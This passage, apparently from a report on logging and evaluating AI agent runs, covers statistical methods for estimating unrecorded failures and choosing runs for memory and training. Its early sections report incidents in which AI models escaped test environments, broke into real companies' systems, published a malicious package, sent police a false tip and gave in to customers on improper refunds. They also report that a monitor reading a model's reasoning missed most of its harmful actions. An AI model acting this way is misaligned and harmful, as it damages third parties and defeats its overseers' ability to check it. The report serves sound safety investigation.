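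In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but the logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

### Searching old runs for a new problem

Complete logs are most valuable when someone learns what to look for only after the runs have ended. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a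 Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the last, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

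Anthropic found all three within a day of starting. The two affected organizations it had reached by the time of the report hadn't noticed anything, so without the stored logs these incidents might never have been discovered. A log of only captured flags would presumably have left out the run in which the model stopped, the behavior Anthropic most wants to see.

The six runs aren't enough to estimate how often Claude attacks real systems when it can, because the estimate also requires the number of runs that went through the faulty environment. Dividing by all 141,006 runs would make the behavior look rarer than it is.

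The first search was also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant logs and missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering material for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million logs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million logs, about 2%, to Claude for closer review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A register that recorded each run's measured network access would have provided a list of runs to check in the first search.

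If Anthropic had kept only a random 5% of its logs, it would have had about a 26% chance of retaining even one of the six runs from the July report, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of retaining at least one from each of the three incidents. A random sample is good for estimating how often common things happen, but finding rare events requires every log. If Anthropic had deleted logs after 180 days, it would also have lost the January run before anyone looked for it in August.

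The full logs also let Anthropic correct its first explanation. In July it had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did until that evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also restarted the unreleased model, and it continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

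The same study shows that an AI monitor isn't fully independent of the agent it checks if it reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, in which the model repeatedly insisted that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, commands and results.

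Other organizations have made similar searches. METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The value of a negative result like this depends on how many runs left a log and how well the scan could recognize an attack.

Keeping logs doesn't ensure that anyone reads them in time. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, less serious than the break-ins, including some in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one example, reported in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July.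 The police department's system marked the tip as spam. According to the department, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

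## Estimating the failures that were never recorded

A run register covers only the runs that start after a company sets it up. For earlier runs, or for a collection that somebody else built, the only option is to estimate the missing failures. The choice of method depends on what information survives besides the collection itself:

| What is known | Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Number of starts and some outcomes | Worst-case bounds | Correct labels on the known runs |
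| The same, with time to investigate a few missing runs | Follow-up of a random subsample | Finding out how nearly all the chosen runs ended |
| Two partial lists of failures, but no count of starts | Capture-recapture | Lists that catch failures independently of each other |
| No count of starts, but access to the live system | Planted failures | Plants that resemble real failures |
| The chance that each run had of being kept | Inverse-probability weighting | Some chance for every run |
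| Starts, and something that changes recording but not success | Selection model | That variable, and an assumed shape for the missing data |

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a company's job scheduler shows 1,000 starts. The company knows that 680 runs succeeded and 20 failed, but not how the other 300 ended. The recorded success rate is 680 out of 700, or 97.1%. The true success rate is between 68%, if all 300 unknown runs failed, and 98%, if they all succeeded. These worst-case bounds need no assumption about why the outcomes are missing.

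In general, let *r* be the share of runs with a known outcome, *q* the success rate among those runs, and *u* the success rate among the rest. Then:

θ = q × r + u × (1 − r)

The data give *q* and *r* but not *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. So θ lies between qr and qr + (1 − r), a range as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing, here 30 percentage points. Manski first proposed this derivation in 1989 and gives it again in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), where he points out that a larger sample doesn't solve the problem because it brings more missing outcomes with it.

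A company that wants a single number could assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that unknown runs succeed as often as known ones. That gives 97.1% again. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment, and it is especially doubtful for agents because crashes and impatient users cause both the failure and the missing record. Anyone who reports 97.1% as the agent's success rate is assuming that about 291 of the 300 unknown runs succeeded.

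Whether the bounds are too wide to be useful depends on the decision. If the company needs an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, a range of 68% to 98% is enough to reject this one. If it needs only 60%, it can accept the agent. If it needs 90%, the range doesn't settle the question. Width is the usual objection to these bounds. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953, then dropped the idea because the results were often so conservative.

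If some labels are wrong, the true success rate can fall outside the bounds. For example, if 50 of the 680 recorded successes are silent failures, the range becomes 63% to 93%. The bounds also describe only these 1,000 runs. Predicting the success rate of future runs requires adding sampling error, which widens the original range of 68% to 98% to about 65% to 99%.

### Following up a random subsample

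Investigating some of the unknown runs narrows the range quickly. Suppose the company picks 60 of the 300 with a random number generator and finds that 15 succeeded. That is a quarter of the sample, which suggests that about 75 of the 300 succeeded. The estimate is then 755 successes in 1,000 runs, or 75.5%.

If M of the N runs are unknown, and a share *p* of the *m* runs followed up were successes, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

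1.96 × (M/N) × √[ p(1 − p)/m × (1 − m/M) ]

The last factor is there because the company has already determined the outcomes of a fifth of the unknown runs and only has to estimate the rest. The margin is 2.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 72.6% to 78.4%. With the same share of successes, following up 30 runs would give a margin of 4.4 points, and following up 120 would give 1.8 points.

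Survey researchers have a method for estimating what is missing when people don't return questionnaires. *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 2004, excerpted from their 1946 paper) recommends sampling twice, mainly to reduce the bias that missing answers cause. The researcher sends cheap questionnaires to many people, then makes a more expensive effort to reach a sample of those who didn't reply. Large surveys still use this method. According to NORC, a survey research organization, the American Community Survey tries post and telephone first, then selects a subsample of the households that answered neither. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that limited telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

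The company has to choose the 60 runs at random and stick to that choice. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, a Statistics Canada paper on business surveys, recommends the same because small firms otherwise in effect choose for themselves whether to take part. If the staff instead follow up the runs they remember, or those with a tidy output folder, their sample will probably contain too many successes.

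Some of the 60 may stay unresolved. Replacing them with easier cases would bring the bias back, so it is better to keep them and apply worst-case bounds. Suppose the company finds 12 successes and 33 failures and can't settle the other 15. The success rate among the 60 is then between 20% and 45%, so the overall rate is between 74.0% and 81.5% before sampling error. This range is still much narrower than 68% to 98%.

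### Finding out how an old run ended

The first step is to apply the success condition to whatever the run left behind, such as a reconciliation file, a database row, a sent email or a payment.

The files may have changed since the run ended. A clerk who gave up on the agent could have done a correct reconciliation by hand, so the investigator should check who created the file and when. Backups and version histories help if somebody has edited it. A missing file is weak evidence of failure if the company regularly clears out old folders.

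Checking for damage can also reveal failures that a task's ordinary test misses. For example, a run can pass the test even though the agent repeated an action and it took effect twice. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades each run twice, once with the ordinary test and once with a program that reads the final databases, the log of calls to other software and the agent's messages.

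If no useful evidence is left, the investigator can ask the user. "Did you use the agent's reconciliation or make your own?" is a better question than "Did it work?", because the user can answer it without judging the agent. Asking about some runs with known outcomes as well shows how reliable users' memories are.

Language models can read conversations with no recorded outcome faster than people can. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses this approach for customer service, where companies often still have the chat transcript when the customer left no rating. The information a model extracts from these transcripts narrows the worst-case bounds, but the model makes mistakes, so its labels need correcting. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the general principle that bounds on a classifier's error rates imply bounds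 on how common something is.

Suppose a model reads all 300 transcripts and labels 110 as successes. If every label were correct, the overall success rate would be 79%. The company then tests the model on the 60 runs it has already investigated, and finds that the model recognizes 90% of successes but also labels 20% of failures as successes. If *s* is the true number of successes among the 300, then 0.9s + 0.2(300 − s) = 110, so *s* is about 71 and the overall rate is 75.1%. But the 20% comes from only 45 failures, and could plausibly be anything from 11% to 34%. That uncertainty alone allows an overall rate anywhere from 69% to 78%, a wider range than the company got from the 60 investigations, so labels used this way can't replace the follow-up.

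Rerunning a task shows whether the agent can do it now, but not whether the original run succeeded. The agent may have a newer model, the supplier may have fixed the broken file, and the provider may be less busy. Even under identical conditions, the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose all 300 unknown runs crashed, and the agent succeeds in 70% of fresh attempts at those tasks. Rerunning them would produce about 210 successes, and counting those as the original outcomes would give a success rate of 89%, when the true rate was 68%.

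### Two incomplete lists of failures

Often nobody has counted how many runs were started, but two separate sources mention some of the failures. Suppose that over the same three months, the help desk received complaints about 120 failed runs and the accountants' notes list 90, with 30 runs appearing in both. Together the two sources contain 180 different failures.

The accountants noted 90 failures, including a quarter (30) of the 120 that the help desk knew about. If they also noted a quarter of *all* failures, the total is 360. This method is called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

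*Some properties of the hypergeometric distribution with applications to zoological sample censuses* (1951), by D. G. Chapman, is the source of a small correction that has become standard. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ failures and share *m*, the estimated total is:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

This gives 121 × 91/31 − 1, or about 354 failures, of which 174 are on neither list. Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues (2026), in *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*, also give the standard formula for the variance:

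(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

The standard error is about 44, so the 95% interval is roughly 268 to 440 failures. If the company also has a complete list of 680 successes, the estimated success rate is 680 out of 1,034 runs, or 66%, with a range of 61% to 72%.

That interval is unreliable when few cases appear on both lists. Sangnawakij and colleagues reanalyzed suicide reports from two Cambodian newspapers, which covered 158 deaths, only 12 of them in both papers. The formula gave a total of 534, with an interval of 300 to 769. They also tried the imputed bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates new lists from the estimated population, and got an interval of 360 to 941. In their simulations, the bootstrap intervals contained the true number about as often as they should, and did so more consistently than the formula's.

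The method depends on several conditions, which Tyers lists for animals in the documentation of a statistical function. Most carry over to runs. Both lists must cover the same population, so their dates have to match. Animals mustn't lose their marks, and likewise the company must be able to recognize a run that appears on both lists. If it overlooks 10 of the 30 matches because the help desk and the accountants use different reference numbers, the estimate rises from 354 to 523. Being on the first list also mustn't affect a run's chance of being on the second, as it would if the help desk forwarded its complaints to the accountants.

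### When both lists catch the same failures

The hardest condition to meet is that the lists are independent. Because conspicuous failures tend to get onto both lists and hard-to-notice ones onto neither, the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate comes out too low.

The effect can be severe. Suppose there were really 1,000 failures, 100 of them conspicuous and 900 quiet, and that the two lists are independent within each group:

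| | Failures | Help desk | Accountants | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 60 | 45 | 27 |
| Quiet | 900 | 60 | 45 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 90 | 30 |

The totals are the same 120, 90 and 30 as before, so the formula still gives 354, barely a third of the true number. If the company can tell the two groups apart, it can estimate each one separately and add the results. But the quiet group's estimate would then depend on only three shared cases.

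Being on one list can also make a failure less likely to appear on another, which makes the estimate too high. For example, if the agent shows an apology whenever it logs an error, users may not bother to complain about those runs. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, report that most of the dependence they have found in practice goes in the other direction, with the same cases tending to appear on multiple lists.

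Lum and Ball examined an official estimate that police in the United States had killed 7,427 people over eight years. The estimate was based on two lists and assumed that being on one list made a killing no more or less likely to be on the other. For one of the lists, 26 states had relied only on the media to find cases, and a killing that reached the news was probably more likely to be on the other list as well. Lum and Ball measured the dependence between similar lists in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, each of which had at least three lists. With that much dependence, the American total would be about 10,000.

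A company can do the same kind of sensitivity analysis. With two lists, the number of failures on neither is (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m multiplied by an odds ratio, which is 1 if the lists are independent and higher if they tend to catch the same cases. For the help desk and the accountants, an odds ratio of 1 gives 180 unseen failures and a total of 360. The total rises to 540 at an odds ratio of 2 and 900 at 4. The police figures imply an odds ratio of about 2.4, but the company can't use that to estimate the ratio for its own lists. With a third list, it could estimate the dependence between each pair.

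A single list can be enough if the same failure can appear on it several times. Suppose a complaints inbox mentions 60 failures once, 20 twice and 10 more often. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao squares the number seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. That is 3,600/40, or 90 unseen failures on top of the 90 in the inbox. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate how much of a search remains unexplored, notes that it gives a minimum. (The paper prints the expression as the total, but in Chao's method it is the number unseen.)

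None of these methods counts failures that had no chance of appearing on any list. If nobody notices a certain kind of wrong total, neither users nor accountants will report it, so the estimate of 354 covers only noticeable failures.

### Planting failures

If the recording system is still running, the company can measure *b*, the chance that a failed run enters the collection, by submitting runs that it knows will fail and counting how many enter. If it submits 50 and 8 enter, *b* is about 8/50, or 0.16.

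Each recorded failure therefore stands for 1/0.16, or about six, real ones. If 97% of the recorded runs in the collection succeeded, there are 30 recorded failures for every 970 successes, and those 30 represent about 188 real failures. The corrected success rate is 970 out of 1,158, or about 84%, which matches the result from the odds formula.

This assumes that the log records every success. The company can check that by planting runs known to succeed, but the result matters less, because the corrected rate rises by less than a percentage point if the log misses 5% of successes.

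The uncertainty in *b* matters much more. With 8 arrivals out of 50, the 95% interval for *b* is about 0.083 to 0.285, so the true success rate could be from 73% to 90%. With 80 arrivals out of 500, that range narrows to 81% to 86%. Both ranges treat the recorded 97% as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater if that figure comes from only a few dozen recorded failures.

If none of the 50 plants arrives, *b* is probably below 6%, by the rule of three. The success rate would then be at most about 66%, with no lower limit. But a collection with a recorded success rate of 97% contains some failures, so the plants must either have all been lost by chance or differ from the failures that are recorded.

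Planted failures have to resemble real ones in every way that affects whether they are recorded. Suppose 70% of real failures are crashes and abandoned runs, which the log never records, and 30% are wrong totals, half of which it records. The true *b* is then 0.15. If the company plants only wrong totals, it will estimate *b* as 0.5 and correct the 97% success rate to 94%, when the right figure is 83%.

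A realistic set of planted failures would include a corrupted supplier file, a process that somebody kills halfway, a session that a clerk closes early, and a reconciliation with a plausible but wrong total. The runs should go through the normal software, and the reviewers shouldn't know which runs are planted. Afterwards, the company should remove the planted runs from its statistics and undo any changes they made.

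Calculating *b* separately for each kind of failure helps because the company rarely knows how common each kind is. Dividing the number of recorded failures of each kind by that kind's *b* estimates how many occurred. This doesn't work for a kind that the log never records, where the recorded count and *b* are both zero and the true number could be anything.

Planting a failure won't always make the run fail. An agent may find another copy of the corrupted file and finish the job, and counting that run as an unrecorded failure would make *b* too low. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* handles a similar problem by checking whether the text of each cue it plants in a task reaches the agent. Somebody should confirm that each run with a planted failure did fail before including it in the 50.

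### Runs kept at known, unequal rates

Suppose a company saves storage by keeping the full logs of all 40 of an agent's failures but only a random 5% of its successes, or 50 runs. Counting only the saved logs gives a success rate of 50 in 90, or 55.6%, which makes the agent look far worse than it is.

The correction weights each kept run by one divided by its probability of being kept. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) introduced this estimator in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* for samples in which some units are more likely to be chosen than others. *Unequal probability sampling* gives the estimated total of any quantity *y* as the sum of *y*/π over the sampled units, where π is each unit's inclusion probability. Here, each kept success counts as 1/0.05, or 20, runs and each failure counts as one. The estimate is 1,000 successes and 40 failures, a success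 rate of 96.2%.

If the software decided on each success separately, it could easily have ended up with 40 or 60 by chance instead of 50. The 95% interval for the number of successes is about 730 to 1,270, but the success rate ranges only from 94.8% to 96.9%. A company with a register can skip this step, because it already has the exact count.

Weighting is more useful for questions that only the full logs can answer. Suppose the agent opened the wrong supplier's file in 20 of the 40 failures and 5 of the 50 successes. The raw share is 25 out of 90, or 28%. The weighted share is (20 + 100)/1,040, or 12%. Five success logs account for 100 of the estimated 120 runs with this error, so one more or one fewer such log would change the weighted share by about two percentage points.

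The method can also reveal silent failures if somebody checks the successes that were kept. If 4 of the 50 turn out to be wrong, they represent about 80 silent failures, and the success rate falls from 96.2% to 88.5%. This correction is rough because it rests on only four cases, but without the random 5% the company would have no successes to check.

Careful checks take a lot of work, so researchers have looked for ways to combine a few of them with many automatic labels. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) do this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, which presents a method for deciding when to stop testing. The method estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. They tried it on SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions, after sorting its failures into 538 categories.

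With a trusted label for every session, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%. When it used less trusted labels and corrected them with trusted labels for some sessions, it needed 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions. The trusted labels also came from language models, so the experiment shows that this approach reduced the number of trusted labels needed, but not that those labels were right.

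Li and colleagues also use inverse-probability weights when testers choose some tasks more often than users would. The testers must know how much more often, and that ratio must have an upper limit. For automatic labels, every true failure must have some minimum chance of a trusted check. Otherwise, the labeler could keep missing the same kind of failure without anyone finding out.

No weighting can make the recorded runs represent runs that had no chance of being kept. A limit calculated from SWE-chat therefore doesn't cover sessions that ended without a commit.

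### Selection models

In the last example, the company set the recording probabilities itself. A company that doesn't know them can try to estimate them with a selection model. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed that selection bias can be treated like the bias from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression, and used this to re-estimate a model of women's labor supply.

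For agent runs, the first step uses features such as task size to predict whether the company knows each run's outcome. This requires a list of every run that was started. The second step predicts success among the runs with known outcomes, adding a term from the first step to account for unmeasured reasons an outcome was recorded. Heckman's original method is designed for continuous outcomes such as hours worked, so predicting success or failure requires a variant.

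The model needs a variable that affects whether a run is recorded but not whether it succeeds. Suppose large batches of invoices fail more often and also go unrecorded more often. If batch size alone predicts recording, the added term depends only on batch size, and the model can separate the two effects only through the exact shape of the curves it assumes. Assuming a different shape could give a different success rate from the same data.

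A random reminder would provide such a variable. Suppose the company asks half its clerks, chosen at random, to enter the outcome of every run:

| Per 100 runs | Successes | Failures | Unknown | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 57 | 3 | 40 | 95% |
| Reminder | 72 | 18 | 10 | 80% |

Because the groups were chosen at random, their true success rates should be about equal. The reminder brought in 30 more outcomes per 100 runs, and only half of these were successes, so the runs that usually go unrecorded do much worse than the rest. A selection model extends this trend to the 10 runs per 100 whose outcomes are still unknown. If at most half of those succeeded, the true success rate is between 72% and 77%.

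Someone who doesn't trust the trend can combine the variable with worst-case bounds instead. The range is 57% to 97% without the reminder and 72% to 82% with it. The true rate has to lie in both ranges, so it is between 72% and 82%. Here the combined range is the same as the second group's, but it can be narrower than any single range. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose data put their patients' survival rates at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%.

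Both approaches fail if the reminder changes the success rate. Clerks who know they must report the outcome may watch the agent more closely and step in when it goes wrong. A selection model also needs some recorded failures, because its second step has no variation to predict if every known outcome is a success.

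## Choosing which failures to keep for reflection and training

Measuring an agent's success rate requires every run, or a sample in which each run's chance of selection is known. A collection meant for improving the agent can leave out most runs, as long as it keeps the useful ones. For example, 20 runs that all show the same mistake with foreign-currency invoices may be the best ones a company has for fixing that mistake, even though they don't show how often the agent succeeds. Developers often keep only the successful runs, both for reflection and for training.

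### What triggers a reflection

AgentEnsemble writes reflections only on accepted work. The older idea is to reflect on failure. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, an agent reviewed its own failed attempt and read the review before trying again. Gestura's *reflection.rs*, a source file from another piece of agent software, works in a similar way. The software scores each response from 0 to 1 and, by default, asks a language model for a reflection only if the score is below 0.6. An empty response scores 0. Any other response starts at 1 and loses points for signs of trouble:

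| Sign | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Tool errors | 0.4 × the share of tool calls that failed |
| Using more than 70% of the allowed steps | up to 0.15 |
| Hitting a token limit | 0.15 |
| A phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm unable to" | 0.25 |

None of these signs shows whether the answer is right. The developers use them because most of the agent's work has no reward that a program can verify. In runs 5 and 6 of the invoice example, the agent delivered wrong totals, but both runs would score 1.0 if their tool calls worked. In run 7, the agent gave up because a file wouldn't open. If half its tool calls failed and it told the user "I'm unable to open the file", the run would score 0.55 and get a reflection. If it said "The file won't open" instead, the run would score 0.8 and get no reflection.

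Gestura can also retry once after a reflection, and it uses the same score to judge whether the retry was better. A retry that avoids tool errors and drops the apology can score 1.0 even if its answer is wrong. Under the default settings, the higher score is enough to move the reflection into long-term memory, unless later outcomes count against it. Gestura could therefore save advice that makes failures harder to notice.

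A third option is to reflect on every run. *Reflection to lessons*, part of the documentation for Mubit, a memory service for agents, describes reflections at the end of each session that can produce "success" and "failure" lessons. But the Python version does this automatically only "on clean exit", so a session that crashes would presumably get no reflection. The documentation also recommends recording the outcome before reflecting, because otherwise the lessons can describe what happened but not what worked.

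| Trigger | What the reflections teach | What they hide |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | How to word a task that the agent can already do | Failures, including those that earlier advice caused |
| Low quality score | How obvious failures happen | Silent failures, and whether successful runs did the same things |
| Every run | How successes and failures differ | Little, if crashed and abandoned runs count too |
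| Random sample of runs | What typical runs look like | Rare failures |

Reflecting on a run requires an extra model call. Reflecting on only a random sample of runs reduces the number of calls, and a company can add all known failures to the sample.

### How bad advice can keep confirming itself

Reflections on accepted runs can create a feedback loop. Suppose the invoice agent has a limit of 100 steps, and its reflections work as they do in AgentEnsemble:

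1. The agent handles a small supplier by opening every invoice before adding anything up, and the accountant accepts the result.
2. A reflection recommends opening every invoice first, and the software adds this advice to later prompts.
3. The advice works well for other small suppliers. Each accepted run leads to another reflection, and the model writing it has no reason to withdraw the advice.
4. With large suppliers, the agent now reaches its step limit before it finishes opening the invoices. It delivers nothing, so no reflection follows.
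5. The next run receives the same advice, which by now has more accepted runs behind it.

The advice can be harmful overall even if every stored reflection is accurate:

| Runs | Accepted without the advice | Accepted with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 70 with small suppliers | 60 | 65 |
| 30 with large suppliers | 24 | 6 |
| All 100 | 84 | 71 |

After 100 runs with the advice, the software has reflected on 71 successes, and its memory contains nothing about the 29 failures, including those with large suppliers.

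Parts of this loop are documented. AgentEnsemble's own documentation confirms that reflections enter later prompts and that failed runs don't produce any. There is also experimental evidence that advice from past runs can make an agent less reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. A language model then compared the successful and failed runs of each task and wrote a plan for the next three runs. The researchers repeated this once more to refine the plan. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent solved in all three runs:

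| Model | No plan | First plan | Refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |

The first plan made Claude significantly less reliable. The researchers suspect that Claude often worked by writing code, which changed things on the computer that the reviewing model couldn't easily see. With the refined plan, the remaining loss was not statistically significant. The reviewing model saw failures as well as successes, so it could correct its advice. AgentEnsemble's reflections can't be corrected this way. The experiment didn't test what happens without such correction, so the claim that harmful advice would persist over many rounds is inferred from AgentEnsemble's design. The claim would also be wrong wherever a person reads the reflections and notices the problem.

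*Terminal Agents*, the August 2026 survey of command-line agents, identifies contamination as a main risk of giving agents a memory and correcting wrong memories as a weak point. The survey bases this judgment on other research and doesn't measure how often contamination happens.

### Adding failures to an agent's memory

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether an agent's memory should include failures. After each task, a language model judges whether the run succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then extracts short lessons, which are strategies from successful runs and pitfalls from failed ones. Before a new task, the system finds the most relevant past runs and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

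They compared this with two earlier methods designed to store only successes. Synapse keeps records of past runs, and AWM extracts reusable workflows from them. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 187 shopping tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites:

| Memory | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| AWM | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% |

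Without a memory, the agent solved 39.0% of the tasks. Lessons from successes therefore let ReasoningBank solve 14 more tasks, and lessons from failures added another six. AWM solved four fewer tasks when its memory included failures, perhaps because a workflow taken from a failed run leads the agent to repeat what went wrong. These differences are small and come from one model on one set of websites, but they suggest that failures help only if the memory treats them as failures.

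*Memory as Belief* (2026) instructs the model extracting lessons to rely on the successful run when a successful run and a failed run conflict. If every run of a task failed, the model may write only a warning or something to check, never a recommended answer.

A company can write useful lessons from its agent's runs without perfect labels. The model that judged the shopping runs for Ouyang and colleagues was right 72.7% of the time. When they simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed, though perfect labels gave the best result. A judge that is wrong in more than a quarter of cases would still be a poor way to measure a success rate.

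### The case for training only on successes

Training changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce example runs, which usually come from a stronger model called the teacher. In a common method called rejection sampling, the teacher attempts many tasks, and the developers check the results and keep only the successful runs.

A model trained to imitate a run will also learn the run's mistakes. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, argues that learning from a teacher's failed solutions works against the rewards the model gets for correct answers, and so makes training less stable. The paper recommends taking failures from the model's own attempts, because these better reflect what it currently gets wrong. The paper doesn't test agents, but the argument would apply to them too.

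One drawback is that easy tasks take up too much of the training data, as they do in any success-only log, so the model trains on few hard ones.

A run that passes its test isn't always a good example. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) points out that an agent may pass by finding a leaked answer or getting around a restriction, and that a failed run may still show sound diagnosis and repair.

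### Training with the failures left in

Two studies of command-line agents compared training sets with and without failures. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and tested the trained models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which describes the training of Nemotron-Terminal, reports the larger difference. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4% when trained on all 264,207 runs of artificially generated tasks, and 5.1% when trained on only the 83,448 successful runs. The success-only set was less than a third of the size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of failures. But size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because another unfiltered set, with 139,841 runs from one of the two task generators, also produced a score of 12.4%.

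In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for training-set size. Roughly 2,300 of their approximately 5,700 runs were successful, so they also trained models on a reduced set of 2,300 runs, which presumably contained both successes and failures.

| Training set | Runs | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
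| Reduced set | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Successes only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Everything, with failures penalized | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

With the same amount of training data, leaving out failures lowered each model's score by 2.3 percentage points, or two tasks out of 89. A difference that small could be due to chance, even though it appears in both models. Training the model to avoid what the failed runs did (last row) gave the worst results. The researchers explain that failed runs contain many correct steps, which this training also discourages.

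Cheng and colleagues suggest two reasons why failures help: failed runs cover harder tasks, and they show the agent correcting errors. There is some evidence against the second reason. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt the same hard tasks five times and compared its longest successful runs with its shortest. The longest runs had more steps with errors (an average of 3.8, against 2.7), so they presumably showed more recoveries. But a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the longest runs scored slightly lower than one trained on the shortest, at 12.7% against 13.9%.

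Yang and colleagues also trained models on failures alone. Trained on 2,500 failed runs, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 16.1% and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.5%. Trained on 1,700 successful runs that had no error messages, they scored 19.1% and 7.9%. The two sets cover different tasks, so the comparison isn't strict, but successes seem to help more per run. Failures alone barely helped the smaller model, which scores about 2.5% without any of this training, but the larger model evidently learned something from them.

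### Choosing runs by how the agent worked

Yang and colleagues think models learn mainly from seeing the teacher check its surroundings before and after it acts. They measured the share of each run's actions that followed a look at the relevant file or folder. The larger model scored 14.6% after training on successful runs with a high share, compared with 11.8% for successful runs of the same tasks with a low share and 13.8% for a random selection of them. The failed runs had about the same share as DeepSeek-V3.2's successful ones, which would explain why models learned anything from them.

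This suggests choosing runs by the quality of the work as well as the result. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* keeps runs in which the agent gathered evidence, tested its work and revised its ideas, even if it never finished the task. It rejects runs that used leaked answers or broke the rules.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared selecting runs by behavior with selecting them by outcome, for agents that train other language models. Selecting by behavior gave an overall score of 30.66, against 26.13 for outcome. However, selecting by outcome improved results in 8 of the 12 test settings, compared with 7 for behavior. The agent trained on runs selected by outcome never completed a training job in two of the settings, which may account for much of its lower score.

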